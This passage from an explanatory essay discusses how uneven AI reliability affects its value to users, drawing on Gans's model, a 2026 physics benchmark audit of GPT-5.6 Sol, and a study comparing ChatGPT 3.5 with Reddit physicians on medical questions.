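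Take λ = 1 and q = 0.25. The average error is 0.33, so using the AI for everything has a value of 1 − 0.33/0.25, or −0.33 per task, and the user should do without it. A user who can see the expected error on each task can use the AI only where it pays. Gans's formulas give these values per task:

| Known tasks per unit | User can't see where the AI is reliable | User can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (doesn't use it) | 0.26 |
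| 2 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Knowing where the AI is reliable is worth 0.26 per task with the weaker AI and 0.13 with the stronger one. A trustworthy warning such as "I'm not sure about this one" can therefore make a mediocre model worth using, but it matters less once the model is good enough to use for every task.

The pessimistic part of Gans's model depends on the assumption that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. Real requests probably cluster around common subjects, where language models have the most training data, so many users may meet fewer gaps than the model's average, while people with unusual work may meet more. The finding that scaling leaves the relative unevenness unchanged also follows partly from how Gans represents scaling, which is as adding known tasks at random. A developer who aimed new training data at the longest gaps would make the gaps more even.

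Morris and colleagues suggest measuring both the unevenness that users perceive and the unevenness on benchmarks. A large difference between the two could mean that people struggle to get a model to perform at its best, or that the benchmarks leave out the tasks they use it for.

### Two claims restated

In a September 2026 audit of the physics benchmark CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.5% over four attempts at each of 54 research-level problems with definite answers, which physicists had checked and sometimes repaired. The model ran at its maximum reasoning effort with the tools of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Low scores on physics benchmarks had encouraged the claim that the best models still struggle with advanced physics. The audit's result is much more favourable, but it covers only these problems. The audit had no comparison group of physicists who answered the same problems under the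 same conditions, so it doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than an expert.

The same paper has better evidence for a dismissive claim about AI's ability in physics. Ansari and colleagues also set GPT-based agents to work on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them. But that result supports a claim only about research, and only about the agents they tried.

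In a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, ChatGPT 3.5 answered 195 questions from Reddit's AskDocs forum, given only as text. Raters judged its answers good or very good 78% of the time, compared with 22% for the physicians who had replied on the forum. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, identifies this study as the source of one version of enthusiasts' broader claim that AI answers medical questions better than doctors do.

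Collins thinks the low human score is more striking. Physicians who answer strangers on Reddit may write quickly, and they can't examine anyone, so 22% is a poor estimate of how well doctors advise their own patients. The ratings also don't show whether anyone who followed the advice got better. ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, so the 78% doesn't show what a model of late 2026 would score.
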